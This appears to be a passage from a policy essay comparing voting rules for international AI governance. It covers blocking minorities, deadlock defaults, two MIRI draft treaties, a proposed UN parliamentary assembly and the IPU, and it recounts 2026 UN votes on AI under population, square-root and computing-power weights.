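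Voting rules only partly explain why the United States stayed out, although Forethought tentatively suggests that it did so because other countries would not agree to weighted voting. In 1982 the Reagan administration rejected the Law of the Sea Convention, which created the Authority, partly because the United States could be outvoted there and partly because of rules on production and sharing technology. In 1994 negotiators rewrote the mining provisions, added the voting chambers and guaranteed the United States a Council seat if it joined. President Clinton signed the new agreement, but ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate, which has never voted on it. In 2012, 34 of the 100 senators said they would vote no, exactly enough to block it.

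The negotiators found a voting rule that satisfied the American government, but a domestic minority still blocked the United States from joining. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under American law for mining in international waters, without the Authority's approval. A world body on AI would face a worse version of this problem if the country that stayed out had most of the leading developers.

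### Blocking minorities and the veto

Any one of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a decision. The other ten members can also block a decision if seven of them withhold support.

| Body | Smallest groups that can block, if all members vote |
|---|---|
| Security Council | One permanent member; any seven members |
| EU Council | Four states with more than 35% of the people; any 13 states |
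| Global Environment Facility | Countries that gave more than 40% of contributions; more than 40% of participants |
| Seabed Authority | Three states in the same four-member chamber; any 13 states |
| Hudson's triad | States with more than a third of the people or contributions; any 65 states |

A permanent member of the Security Council can block a decision alone and cannot lose its veto without its own consent. A blocking minority usually needs several governments to stay together, and the other side can win some of them over with concessions. The governments able to form such a minority can also change as populations and contributions change.

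That doesn't make a blocking minority more democratic, since the 65 states that could block Hudson's triad have only slightly more people between them than France, and far fewer than China. Their advantage is that none of them could block every decision it disliked by itself, as the United States or China can in the Security Council.

### What deadlock does to an AI project

Requiring extra majorities protects people against decisions, but not against the consequences of failing to decide. In the five-state example with three counts, a proposal passes in 7 of 32 voting patterns. An AI project therefore goes ahead in 25 patterns if the proposal is to halt it, but in only 7 if the proposal is to permit it.

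Under Hudson's triad, if halting a project needed approval, the United States and China could together keep it running even if every other government wanted it stopped. A government that wants to protect its companies will therefore ask for a rule that requires many majorities to approve a halt and as few as possible to approve a licence.

The best argument for making companies wait is that approving a project by mistake might be impossible to undo, whereas a mistaken halt only delays it. Delay can do great harm too, for example if the system would have helped to cure a disease. And a halt caused by deadlock could last indefinitely, because the states may never agree to permit the project. States with a blocking minority could also demand money or access to models in return for their consent. Poor countries may deserve both, but their demands would have nothing to do with whether the project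 was safe.

The case for requiring approval is strong for a system that could escape human control and weak for ordinary software, so the default should probably depend on how dangerous the project is. Somebody must then decide which projects count as dangerous, and there must be another default in case that decision is deadlocked.

Some organisations set a deadline for decisions. When the Seabed Authority's technical commission recommends a mining plan, the Council can reject it only with two-thirds of the votes and a majority in every chamber. If the Council reaches no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. Requiring a majority in every chamber makes most Council decisions harder, but in this case it makes permission to mine easier to get. For AI, a similar deadline would benefit a developer whose government could stall the vote until the deadline passed.

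A legal default also needs enforcement. If a company can train a system without permission and nobody can stop it, development can continue during a deadlock even if the treaty forbids it.

### Two drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, drafted two sets of rules in 2025. Under both, states would by default ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, fewer than developers used for some of that year's leading models, and would supervise runs between 10^22 and 10^24. But the drafts give the power to decide to very different groups.

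*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts an Executive Council of two members, the United States and China, in charge. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and all parties to the treaty elect the other ten. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto.

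| Decision | Two-member council | Fifteen-member council |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training run | Inspectors from both countries must approve it in writing | Goes ahead if the agency does not reply within 30 days or ask for more time |
| Exception to the ban | The technical body may grant it, but either country can veto | Two-thirds of the council |
| Emergency change to the limits | Lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve | Lapses after 30 days unless a majority approves |
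| Inspection of a suspected site | Both countries must agree | Majority of the council |
| Amendment | Both countries must agree | No party may reject it |

The two-member council is an extreme form of capability weighting combined with unanimity. Scher and colleagues choose the United States and China because no agreement would work without them, and keep the council small so that it can react quickly. Together the two countries have about 21 per cent of the world's people. Other parties may suggest amendments, but the council can ignore these suggestions and can adopt amendments that bind the other parties without their consent. A party that objects may leave after 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

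The fifteen-member council is closer to one state, one vote, with some seats reserved for powerful states. If all members attend, eight can approve an inspection, so the elected members could outvote all five permanent ones. Neither draft requires a second majority, such as a majority of the world's population.

Deadlock in the two-member council would leave the ban in place, as its designers intend. But it would also block inspections, so either country could veto an inspection of its own suspected site. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries use their own intelligence services, and it allows any party to attack facilities as a last resort. If the council deadlocked, states might then have to choose between accepting a suspected violation and using force.

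Deadlock could also weaken the ban over time. As algorithms improve, a limit of 10^24 would allow increasingly dangerous models unless somebody lowered it. The head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the American or Chinese government could restore the old limit by refusing to agree.

Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may join the council. New members would make it more representative, but each would get a veto. If members voted at random, a council of two would approve one change in four, and a council of five would approve one in 32.

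## A parliamentary assembly at the United Nations

Each country's government casts its vote on these councils, so people who oppose that government have no one there to represent them. A UN parliamentary assembly would instead seat several legislators or elected members from each country, including some from opposition parties, and each would vote separately. The Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly expects these members to worry less about diplomacy than ambassadors do and to monitor the UN more closely.

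Letting a state's members vote separately, rather than as a block, can change the result. In Życzkowski and Słomczyński's example of seven states, a proposal that only 39 per cent of the people want passes when each state casts a block vote proportional to its population. Suppose instead that there is one member for every million of the 100 million inhabitants, and that each state's members divide as its people do. The largest state's members split 25 to 24 in favour. Each of the three middle-sized states sends 4 supporters and 12 opponents, and each of the three smallest sends one supporter. The proposal now fails by 60 to 40, very close to the division among the people.

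Real members would follow opinion less closely, because voters who choose a party for its tax policy also get its AI policy. But they could disagree with their governments in public. For example, the American government voted against the UN's Scientific Panel, while Lori Trahan, a member of the House of Representatives, has co-sponsored a bill to strengthen oversight of advanced AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, listed her as a speaker at its webinar *Extreme risks from AI*. In a parliamentary assembly she could vote against the White House, which an American diplomat cannot do.

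### A century of proposals

The founders of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, considered giving it a people's assembly, according to the encyclopedia article *United Nations Parliamentary Assembly*. In November 1945 Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Commons that he wanted a study of a world assembly elected directly by the people. The UN Charter, which gives every seat to governments, was already in force. The conference that drafted the Charter had rejected a Philippine proposal to let the General Assembly make law, according to *The parliament of the world?* (Deplano 2020).

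The Committee for a Democratic UN, a Berlin group now called Democracy Without Borders, launched the present campaign in 2007. By December 2025 it had the support of more than 1,800 members of parliament from 138 countries. They make up at most about 4 per cent of the world's roughly 44,000 national legislators, and the share is lower if the count includes former members, as an earlier count of 1,600 did. The European Parliament, as an institution, recommended the proposal to EU governments in July 2018.

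### Advice first, laws later

The campaign wants to start with a modest assembly and let it grow. In *Eine Parlamentarische Versammlung bei den Vereinten Nationen?*, a talk from the mid-2000s, Andreas Bummel, who chaired the Berlin committee, proposed an advisory body attached to the General Assembly. The General Assembly could create it without amending the Charter. The body would pass resolutions on anything the General Assembly may discuss and submit them to governments, which could ignore them. Bummel estimated the cost at about 100 million euros a year.

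Bummel compared three ways of choosing the members. Direct election would give them the strongest mandate and let them work on UN business full time, but he thought it too expensive and too novel for a first step. Parliaments could send some of their own members, as they already do to several regional assemblies. This is simple, but those members already have a demanding job at home and may neglect the new one. Parliaments could also elect outsiders, who would have time for the work but only an indirect mandate. Bummel chose to begin with members of parliament. The campaign now suggests that each country choose between direct election and selection by its parliament, with direct election everywhere as the eventual aim.

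The members' powers would also grow, starting with rights to information and oversight and later including a share in making law. Democracy Without Borders would expand those powers as the assembly became more democratic. This is a sensible condition, but somebody would have to judge whether the assembly had met it, and a government that wanted a weak assembly could keep it weak by refusing to hold free elections. *A Renewed World Organization for the 21st Century* (Bummel, 2018) describes a final stage in which a world parliament sits beside the General Assembly, its members form political groups instead of national ones, and the two bodies elect a committee that replaces the Security Council.

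The European Parliament is the main reason to think a consultative assembly at the UN could grow into a lawmaking one. It began in 1952 as a consultative assembly whose members came from national parliaments. Voters first elected it directly in 1979, and in 1993 it gained the right to decide some laws jointly with governments, a procedure that now covers most EU legislation. Its members, who come from 27 countries and sit by party rather than by nation, helped write the EU's AI Act, which sets binding rules for AI companies, and approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

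The European Parliament took 41 years to move from consultation to joint decisions. A UN assembly that opened in 2027 and developed at the same pace would reach that point in 2068. The European Parliament also had advantages that a UN assembly would lack. Its members came from democracies whose governments had already agreed to make common laws that courts would enforce, and the Parliament could demand a share of that power. The General Assembly makes almost no binding law for states, so a parliamentary assembly beside it would have very little power to share.

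### How many seats each country would get

Most designs use degressive proportionality, which gives larger countries more seats but fewer per inhabitant. The European Parliament does this too, giving each country at least 6 and at most 96 seats. In *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP*, Müller (2024) calculates that a vote in Malta can have almost ten times the impact of one in Germany.

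*A democratic world parliament is possible, study concludes* (Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly, 2009) summarises four models for a UN parliamentary assembly that Bummel published that year. The models have between 675 and 809 seats, with at least two for each country so that both the majority and the minority in its parliament can send someone. Two rely mainly on population, while the other two also take account of a country's share of the UN budget. Across the campaign's published models, China's share of the seats ranges from 3 to 10 per cent and India's from 2.8 to 9 per cent. In an assembly of 800, China would have between 24 and 80 members and India between 22 and 72.

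A simple calculation comes close to both ends of these ranges. If each of the 193 states gets two of the 800 seats, 414 remain. The table shows those 414 allocated in proportion either to population or to its square root, using the UN's population estimates for 2025.

| State | Seats, rest by population | Inhabitants per seat | Seats, rest by square root | Inhabitants per seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
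| India | 76 | 19 million | 21 | 70 million |
| China | 74 | 19 million | 21 | 67 million |
| United States | 20 | 17 million | 11 | 32 million |
| Tuvalu | 2 | under 5,000 | 2 | under 5,000 |

Even in the version that favours large countries, a Tuvaluan has about 4,000 times as much representation as an Indian. This is far less unequal than the General Assembly, where the ratio is about 150,000 to one, but it still fails the test of equality of persons. Members from countries with about a fifth of the world's people could form a majority. If the 414 seats were allocated in proportion to the square root of population, members from countries with about a tenth of the world's people could do so.

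Strict equality would solve this, but each of the 800 members would then represent about 10 million people, and the 97 smallest states each have fewer than that. They would have to share members with their neighbours, and most of them would have no member of their own in an assembly meant to represent the world. The inequality that comes from giving each state two seats is reasonable in an advisory assembly, but it is harder to justify if the members are choosing the values of a system that will rule everyone.

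### An assembly to supervise AI

A Democracy Without Borders article from about 2023 applies the idea to AI. It proposes a UN convention on AI, an expert panel, and a world authority that would inspect AI projects, including military ones. A parliamentary assembly would supervise all this. Since the UN has no such assembly, the convention would set up a special AI Assembly and could include a clause transferring the AI Assembly's work to a general parliamentary assembly later.

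The argument is that AI's problems cross borders and so need a world regime, which in turn needs democratic input. Both steps are plausible for systems that could escape human control. But democratic input does not have to come from a parliament, and the article leaves out who would sit in this one and what its members could do if they found something wrong. A national parliament can supervise a ministry because it can summon the minister and cut the budget. Inspectors could ignore the members of an AI Assembly unless the convention gave those members similar rights, such as access to inspection reports and a vote on the inspectors' funding.

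Bummel's older case for parliamentary oversight is more convincing than a general appeal to democracy. He pointed to the Oil-for-Food Programme, in which governments on the Security Council apparently knew that Iraq was selling oil illegally, and argued that the UN needed a body that could investigate such matters on its own initiative. Governments in charge of AI inspections might likewise overlook a violation by an ally or by one of their own companies. Opposition legislators would have good reason to investigate, because a scandal would hurt their rivals at home.

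Inspectors could not sensibly share every report with 800 politicians from rival countries, because some reports might describe how to build a dangerous model or break into a data centre. National parliaments often deal with intelligence agencies through a small committee, and an AI Assembly could handle secret reports the same way. The choice of perhaps a dozen committee members would then matter more than the distribution of all the other seats, and the United States and China would both insist on a place.

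Since the article appeared, the UN has created an expert panel and a dialogue but no convention or inspectorate, so an AI Assembly set up today would have very little to supervise.

### What the Inter-Parliamentary Union already does

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), founded in 1889, is the world organisation of national parliaments. It has 183 members, but the United States Congress is not one of them, which is a weakness for any work on AI. Under the IPU's *Provisional table showing the allocation of votes at the 150th Assembly* (2025), every parliament gets 10 votes, plus up to 13 more for population. India and China have 23 votes each and Tuvalu has 10, so India has one vote for about 63 million people and Tuvalu has one for about 1,000. The IPU already lets a delegation split its votes, which is one of the main features that campaigners for a UN assembly want.

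In October 2024 the IPU's members unanimously adopted a resolution on AI, democracy and human rights, drafted by legislators from Canada and Tanzania. The committee's text, IPU's *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy, human rights* (2024), insists on equal participation by all countries in debates on AI rules and expresses alarm at lobbying by big technology companies. It also asks the IPU to look for ways to give parliaments a voice in AI talks at international organisations.

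More than 200 legislators and parliamentary staff from 65 countries met in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025. In the IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025), they demanded "an equal voice for the Global South" and rejected the concentration of power over AI "in the hands of a few actors". They called for quick agreement on red lines that AI must not cross, but did not specify any. Most of their 13 recommendations concern what parliaments should do at home, such as checking whether existing laws cover AI and setting up committees to scrutinise it. Under others, parliaments would take part in international talks on AI, exchange experience and help design a shared AI platform.

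The declaration is weak evidence of what the world's people want. Two-thirds of UN member states had nobody in Kuala Lumpur, and some attendees were unelected parliamentary officials. It is better evidence that legislators from very different countries can agree on a general text, though governments had already done so at the UN in 2024.

Parliaments' practical work at home may matter more. In *AI is a question of power*, Martin Chungong, Secretary General of the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), writes that over 60 parliaments took some action on AI in the two years to February 2026, from hearings to new laws. He thinks legislators bring knowledge of how AI affects their constituents, which international talks have mostly lacked. The IPU co-hosted a side event on parliamentary oversight at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, and speakers at another event that week warned that many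 parliaments, especially in the global South, need more technical advice to keep up (IPU 2026). A parliament that cannot assess AI policy at home would send poorly prepared members to a world assembly.

Some campaigners want to turn the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) into the UN parliamentary assembly. Bummel took the idea seriously but pointed out that an association of parliaments is different from a body that represents populations. He wondered why, more than a century after the IPU was founded, even politically active citizens did not think of it as their representative. The IPU has also guarded its independence from the UN.

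### Members from countries without free elections

The most serious objection is that many members would come from parliaments that were not freely elected. Saudi Arabia's king appoints all the members of its consultative assembly, which has 15 votes in the Inter-Parliamentary Union. North Korea has 14 votes and Norway has 12.

Bummel expected democracies to have a majority in his UN assembly. Using ratings from the American organisation Freedom House, he calculated in 2009 that electoral democracies would hold between 56.9 and 67.1 per cent of the seats, depending on the model.

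A more recent index gives a much worse result. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies at the end of 2024, home to 72 per cent of the world's people. Its definition includes countries whose elections are not free and fair. If each state got two seats and the rest were allocated by population, these countries would get nearly 60 per cent of the 800 seats. A few of the 91, such as Hong Kong, are not UN members, but they hardly affect the total.

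The result depends heavily on India, which V-Dem classifies as an autocracy. Many people would dispute that, since Indian voters do sometimes vote out their governments. If India's 76 members are counted as coming from a democracy, the autocracies' share falls to about half. Because V-Dem and Freedom House use different standards, comparing the two calculations does not show how far democracy has declined since 2009. The V-Dem calculation does undermine the campaign's assurance that democracies would have a majority, since under V-Dem's classification they would not.

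The Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly replies that a seat does not belong to a government. Its *How many seats would go to country X, Y, Z?* proposes that governments may not appoint delegates, that each delegation must include opposition parties in its parliament, and that the assembly may judge whether its members are independent. This could help in a country such as Türkiye, where opposition parties hold many seats in parliament, but it would do little in China, where every legal party accepts the leadership of the Communist Party.

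Judging whether a delegation is fair is also difficult. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, is made up of legislators from member states and requires each delegation to represent its parliament's parties fairly. Several delegations were challenged on this ground in 2010, although the assembly had never officially defined fair representation. In a world assembly, members from unfree countries could hold half the seats or more, and they would help judge whether one another's delegations were fair.

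The campaign also suggests secret ballots, so that a dictatorship could not punish a delegate for voting against its wishes. But secrecy would also prevent German or Brazilian voters from finding out whether their representative had supported a ban on dangerous AI systems, so the assembly would not be accountable to them. Publishing the votes would let those voters check, but members from unfree countries would then vote as their governments told them to. Publishing only the votes of freely elected members would solve both problems, but it would require an official list of countries with free elections, which the campaign hopes to avoid.

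Bummel argued for admitting these parliaments partly because he hoped that contact with real legislators would encourage their "pseudo-parliamentarians" to push for democracy at home. Russia's experience is discouraging, because elections there became less free while its legislators sat in PACE, with interruptions, from 1996 until Russia was expelled in 2022. One case is not conclusive, but this hope is a poor reason to give such members a vote on binding rules. The risk is smaller in an advisory assembly, and excluding these parliaments would also silence their few genuine opposition members.

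### Distance, weakness and delay

Even in free countries, members would be remote from voters. With 800 seats, the average member would represent 10 million people, about 16 times as many as a member of the European Parliament. Turnout in European elections fell from 62 per cent in 1979 to 43 per cent in 2014, even though the Parliament had become much more powerful, before recovering to 51 per cent in 2024. Members sent by national parliaments would face voters at home, but few people would base their vote on a candidate's record at the UN. Defenders can fairly reply that voters have even less control over an ambassador. The assembly would still be more accountable than the General Assembly if its members' votes were public.

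Campaigners also face a dilemma over how much power the assembly should have. Governments might tolerate an advisory assembly because they could ignore it. *World Parliamentary Assembly*, a scholarly chapter, defends one as an interim "second chamber" that would make the UN more legitimate ahead of larger reforms. But Deplano argues that an assembly able to pass binding laws would require changes so radical that they would amount to replacing the UN with a new system.

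One clear benefit of joint decisions is that the 97 smallest states could no longer decide anything by themselves. They can outvote the rest in the General Assembly, but they would have only about a quarter of the parliamentary seats. However, a proposal would have to pass one more vote, so deadlock would be more likely, as it is under a double majority.

A parliamentary assembly could also be too slow to govern advanced AI. EU institutions are unusually well equipped to make law, yet the AI Act took over three years to go from first draft in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared halfway through, and negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models. In a report for PACE, Bergamini (2026) warns that efforts to make AI safe and bring it under democratic control are not keeping up with the technology. An assembly of part-time members who met a few times a year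 would be even slower, and could order a halt to a training run after the run had finished.

A parliament could handle urgent decisions by setting limits in advance, letting a technical body act in an emergency, and reviewing the action afterwards, much as national parliaments do with emergency powers. Long public debate would be an advantage in deciding what values a very powerful system should have, provided that developers had to wait for the result.

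### Members drawn by lot

A lottery would avoid elections. Organisers of the Global Assembly in 2021 used one to choose 100 people from around the world to discuss climate change. A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly followed in September 2024, with backing from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, and Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* describes work on a version for AI. If everyone had the same chance of selection, a group of 100 would include about 18 Indians and 17 Chinese, but a Tuvaluan only about once in 8,600 draws. A lottery could reach people in unfree countries whom no parliament represents, if their governments let them take part and did not punish them for what they said. The members would resemble the world's population more closely than politicians do, though 100 people are too few to measure opinion precisely. But nobody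 would have authorised them to decide for anyone else, and nobody could vote them out, so they are better suited to advising on AI's values than to choosing those values.

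## The UN's AI votes recounted under other schemes

A designer can apply the other schemes to votes that governments have already cast, but not an assembly of legislators, because nobody knows how the legislators would have voted on AI. UN members divided twice over civilian AI in 2026. In February they appointed the Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2, and in November the Second Committee approved Russia's draft on AI governance by 79 to 57. Both decisions would still pass if votes were proportional to population, but would fail if votes were proportional to AI computing power.

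The recounts use two measures of support. The first divides the votes for a proposal by the votes for and against it, leaving out abstentions, as the Assembly does. On this measure, support was 98 per cent in February and 58 per cent in November. The second divides the votes for a proposal by the votes all 193 members could cast, which gives 61 and 41 per cent. For the other schemes, the same two calculations use people, square-root votes or computing power in place of states.

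### Who voted which way

The UN press release on the February vote names the two states that voted against (the United States and Paraguay) and the two that abstained (Tunisia and Ukraine), but not the 117 that voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting, does not list them either. Associated Press reported that China and Russia voted in favour, along with unnamed American allies in Europe and Asia.

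Group statements cannot show how the states that did not vote would have voted. Uruguay supported the list of experts on behalf of the Group of 77, but two members of that group, Paraguay and Tunisia, did not vote for it. Ukraine abstained and then joined the European Union's statement of welcome. Spain's delegate told the Assembly after the vote that the Panel had "the full backing of the Member States", although 76 of the 193 had not voted in favour.

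Most of those 76 did not vote at all, and turnout was unusually low. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Abstimmungsverhalten der CH in der 80 UNO GV* (2026) lists ten recorded votes on Assembly resolutions between January and May 2026, in which between 129 and 185 states took part. Only 121 took part in the vote on the Panel, compared with 152 in the vote on an International Coffee Day.

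More countries' votes are known for November. The 79 supporters included Russia and its four co-sponsors (Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea), along with Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran, Mexico and Qatar. EconoTimes lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay among the 57 opponents, and Ireland spoke against the draft for the EU. If all 27 EU members voted against it, as they probably did, 12 supporters and 36 opponents are known, which leaves 67 supporters and 21 opponents unidentified.

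The UN may soon fill this gap. Its *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025), which gives each state's vote, is dated 9 December 2025, about two weeks after one of the votes it covers. A similar list for 2026 would turn the November ranges below into exact figures.

Turnout also provides evidence about the disputed number of abstentions in the November AI vote. At the same meeting, 184 states took part in the trade vote and 183 in the vote on sandstorms. The AI vote would have had 183 participants with 47 abstentions but only 178 with 42, which makes the lower figure less likely. The difference doesn't affect a recount that leaves out abstentions.

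### The weights

The population weights are the UN's estimates for 2025, which total about 8.18 billion people across its member states. The table shows the nine most populous states and the EU, with what is known of their votes.

| State | Inhabitants | Share by population | Share by square root | February | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,464 million | 17.9% | 4.6% | Unknown | For |
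| China | 1,416 million | 17.3% | 4.5% | For | For |
| United States | 347 million | 4.2% | 2.3% | Against | Against |
| Indonesia | 286 million | 3.5% | 2.0% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pakistan | 255 million | 3.1% | 1.9% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nigeria | 238 million | 2.9% | 1.9% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Brazil | 213 million | 2.6% | 1.8% | Unknown | For |
| Bangladesh | 176 million | 2.1% | 1.6% | Unknown | Unknown |
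| Russia | 144 million | 1.8% | 1.4% | For | For |
| 27 EU members | 449 million | 5.5% | 11.1% | Unknown | Against (assumed) |

For AI computing power, the recount uses the Scientific Panel's figures for the 500 largest known clusters in 2025. The United States had 75 per cent, China 15 per cent and the rest of the world 10 per cent. These shares are much less reliable than the population figures. The research group Epoch AI, whose 2025 survey of about 500 clusters produced the same shares, estimated that its list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Companies and armies have reasons to keep clusters secret, and the industry changes so quickly that year-old figures may be out of date.

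### How the ranges work

Where votes are unknown, the recount works out the lowest and highest support that the totals allow. February's population count shows how. The United States and Paraguay have 354 million people between them. China and Russia have 1,560 million, and another 115 states voted yes. If those 115 were the least populous states available, they would add 488 million people, for a total of 2,048 million in favour. The lowest possible support is therefore

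2,048 / (2,048 + 354) = 85 per cent.

If the 115 were the most populous states available, the yes side would have about 7,670 million people, or 96 per cent.

In the November vote, 67 supporters and 21 opponents are unidentified. Support is lowest if the 67 are the smallest countries they could be and the 21 are the largest. The known supporters have 3,649 million people, and the 67 smallest would add 116 million. The known opponents have 1,083 million, and the 21 largest would add 2,176 million. The lowest possible support is therefore 3,765 million people out of 7,024 million, or 54 per cent.

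These figures are upper and lower bounds, and the true figure is unlikely to be at either end. November's low figure is right only if Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Bangladesh and Ethiopia all voted with the United States and nearly every unnamed supporter was a tiny country.

### The results

The next table gives support as a share of the votes for and against. "Open" means that the known votes do not settle the result. The double majority uses the same threshold for states and for people.

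| Scheme | February support | Simple majority | Two-thirds | November support | Simple majority | Two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 98% | Passes | Passes | 58% | Passes | Fails |
| Population | 85–96% | Passes | Passes | 54–86% | Passes | Open |
| Square root of population | 92–97% | Passes | Passes | 39–78% | Open | Open |
| AI computing power | 17–25% | Fails | Fails | 15–25% | Fails | Fails |
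| Double majority | 98% of states, 85–96% of people | Passes | Passes | 58% of states, 54–86% of people | Passes | Fails |

Counting people instead of states would not have changed the result in February, when only two states voted no, one of them with 7 million inhabitants. In November it could have changed the result if a two-thirds majority had been required. The draft falls short of two-thirds when each state has one vote, but it may reach two-thirds when votes are weighted by population, because India and China supported it. Supporters have 77 per cent of the combined population of the states whose November votes are known or assumed.

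A double majority at two-thirds would have stopped the November draft, even if its supporters had 86 per cent of the people, because it would have fallen short in the count of states. The second count protects opposing states that are many but have a small combined population. Here they included most of the world's rich democracies, so the protection would not have gone mainly to weak states.

### Why the Panel fails on computing power

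Nearly every state that voted supported February's motion, but it would have failed badly if votes had been weighted by computing power. The United States would have held 75 per cent of the weight, so it could not have been outvoted even if every other member, including Paraguay, had attended and voted yes. China is the only other member whose vote would have made much difference to the total.

With that much weight, the United States could have blocked the Panel and also passed a resolution of its own against the votes of the other 192 members, whether the vote required a simple majority or two-thirds, so it would have had all the voting power.

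Low turnout would also have helped the United States. If it held only 45 per cent of the weight, the other members could outvote it by voting together, but not if members with more than 10 per cent of the weight were absent or abstained.

The poor quality of the data probably does not change the result. If the list of known clusters covered 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, the United States would still have more than half of the total as long as it had at least about 46 per cent of the unlisted computing power. Counting clusters by their owners' nationality would probably raise the American share further, since American companies also run data centres abroad. But a chip count from 2025 is a poor guide to 2027. And if one estimate gave a member all the power while another gave it less than half the votes, members would keep disputing the estimate.

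A cap would make the February vote close. If the Assembly copied the 40 per cent cap in Intelsat's permanent agreement, the United States would lose 35 points and each of the other 192 members would gain 0.18. The 117 supporters would then have at least 36.3 per cent of the total weight, and the two opponents 40.2. Support on the first measure would be between 47 and 54 per cent, depending on how many of the remaining 10 points of computing power belonged to states that voted yes. The motion would pass if those states had at least 4 of the 10 points, which is likely if American allies in Europe and Asia voted for it. The November draft would get at most 44 per cent under the same cap and would still fail.

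### The countries that decide

Under one state, one vote, no single country decided either result. In November, 11 supporters would have had to change sides to produce a 68–68 tie, and a tied proposal fails. Together, the abstaining states mattered more than any one large power. If they had all voted no, support would have fallen to 43 or 44 per cent. If they had all voted yes, it would have risen to 68 or 69 per cent, enough for a two-thirds majority.

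Weighting by population makes India and China the most important members in November. They have 2,880 million of the 3,649 million people in the known supporting states. With both in favour, the draft is certain to win a simple majority, given the assumption about the EU. If either had abstained, the known votes would no longer guarantee it. (Without the EU assumption, the lowest possible support is just under 50 per cent, so the draft would be very likely to pass but not certain.)

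The two-thirds result depends on large countries whose votes are unknown. The 21 unidentified opponents would need a combined population of about 800 million to defeat the draft at that threshold. Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria have 779 million people, so those three and a few smaller states could reach that total, but opposition on that scale seems unlikely. Eleven states that joined the EU's February statement, among them South Korea, Israel and Ukraine, are more obvious candidates, but together they have only 118 million people.

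Under square-root weighting, the 12 known supporters and 36 known opponents in the November vote are almost exactly tied, with 18.3 per cent of all votes each. India and China have most of the people on the supporting side, but the square root shrinks their lead and gives the EU more votes than the two combined. The result therefore depends on the states whose votes are unknown, where the other 67 supporters almost certainly outweigh the other 21 opponents. If the 67 had the average weight of the states in this group, no 21 opponents from it could outvote them.

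The draft would probably have passed by population and by the square root of population, as well as by state. For the November vote, the choice among these three schemes matters less than the choice of threshold, and far less than the choice between counting people and counting chips.

### Support among all members

Abstentions and absences lower support on the second measure, which divides by the votes of the full membership.

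| Scheme | February | November |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 61% | 41% |
| Population | 25–94% | 46–84% |
| Square root of population | 30–87% | 27–69% |
| AI computing power | 15–25% | 15–25% |

The February appointment passes by a majority of all states but not by two-thirds of them. Too few states voted for the November draft for it to pass under a double majority of the whole membership or the EU's version of that rule, whatever their populations.

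February's 117 supporters could represent anywhere from a quarter of the people in UN member states to nearly all of them, a range too wide to be much help. India's vote affects the range most. If India voted yes, the lowest figure rises from 25 to 43 per cent, which is still not a proven majority. The lowest figure is higher for the November draft than for the Panel because the published accounts name more of the draft's large supporters, so the table doesn't show that the draft had broader popular backing.

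Even if the figures were exact, the recount would measure governments' votes, not people's opinions. It treats India's vote in November as the view of 1,464 million people, although they were not consulted.

### How governments would vote under other rules

A recount applies new weights to the votes governments actually cast, but those votes would have changed under a different scheme. Russia could win in the committee with the votes of many small states. If votes had been weighted by population, Russia would have had much more reason to rewrite its text to suit Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria, and the EU would have lobbied those governments against it. If votes had been weighted by computing power, Russia would probably not have submitted the draft, since it could not have passed without American consent.

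The February votes would have changed too. The American delegate urged others to vote no, and only Paraguay did. Some of the 117 may have found it easy to go against the United States because the outcome was never in doubt and the Panel had no power to give orders. The same governments might have been more careful if their votes could have decided the matter, or if the Panel could have stopped a training run. Some of the 72 missing delegations would also have turned up for a close vote.

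Abstentions are the hardest votes to reinterpret. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of one expert, and Zambia abstained in November over money for poorer countries, so counting either abstention as half a vote against would misrepresent it. If abstentions had counted as opposition, Ukraine might have accepted an expert it distrusted and voted yes rather than help defeat a panel it wanted. Zambia could have used its vote to bargain for the money.

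The recounts are therefore poor predictions of what the UN would have decided under other rules, but they are more reliable about who could have stopped a decision. Under population or square-root weighting, bargaining could change the November result because no single state has enough votes to decide it. Under computing weights without a cap, the other 192 members could change the result only by persuading the United States.

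## Winning acceptance from governments and the public

Governments can adopt a new representation scheme only under existing rules, which give some of them a chance to block it. The UN General Assembly can create an advisory body on AI by majority vote, but giving states unequal votes in the Assembly itself would require the agreement of all five permanent members of the Security Council and of many small states that would lose influence.

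### Four legal routes

A General Assembly resolution is the quickest route, and no single state can block it. But each state would still have one vote, because the UN Charter sets that rule and a resolution cannot amend the Charter. The Assembly could still ask UN officials to publish, next to each result, the share of the world's people whose governments voted for it. That figure would have no legal effect, but it would embarrass anyone who claimed that a majority of very small states spoke for humanity.

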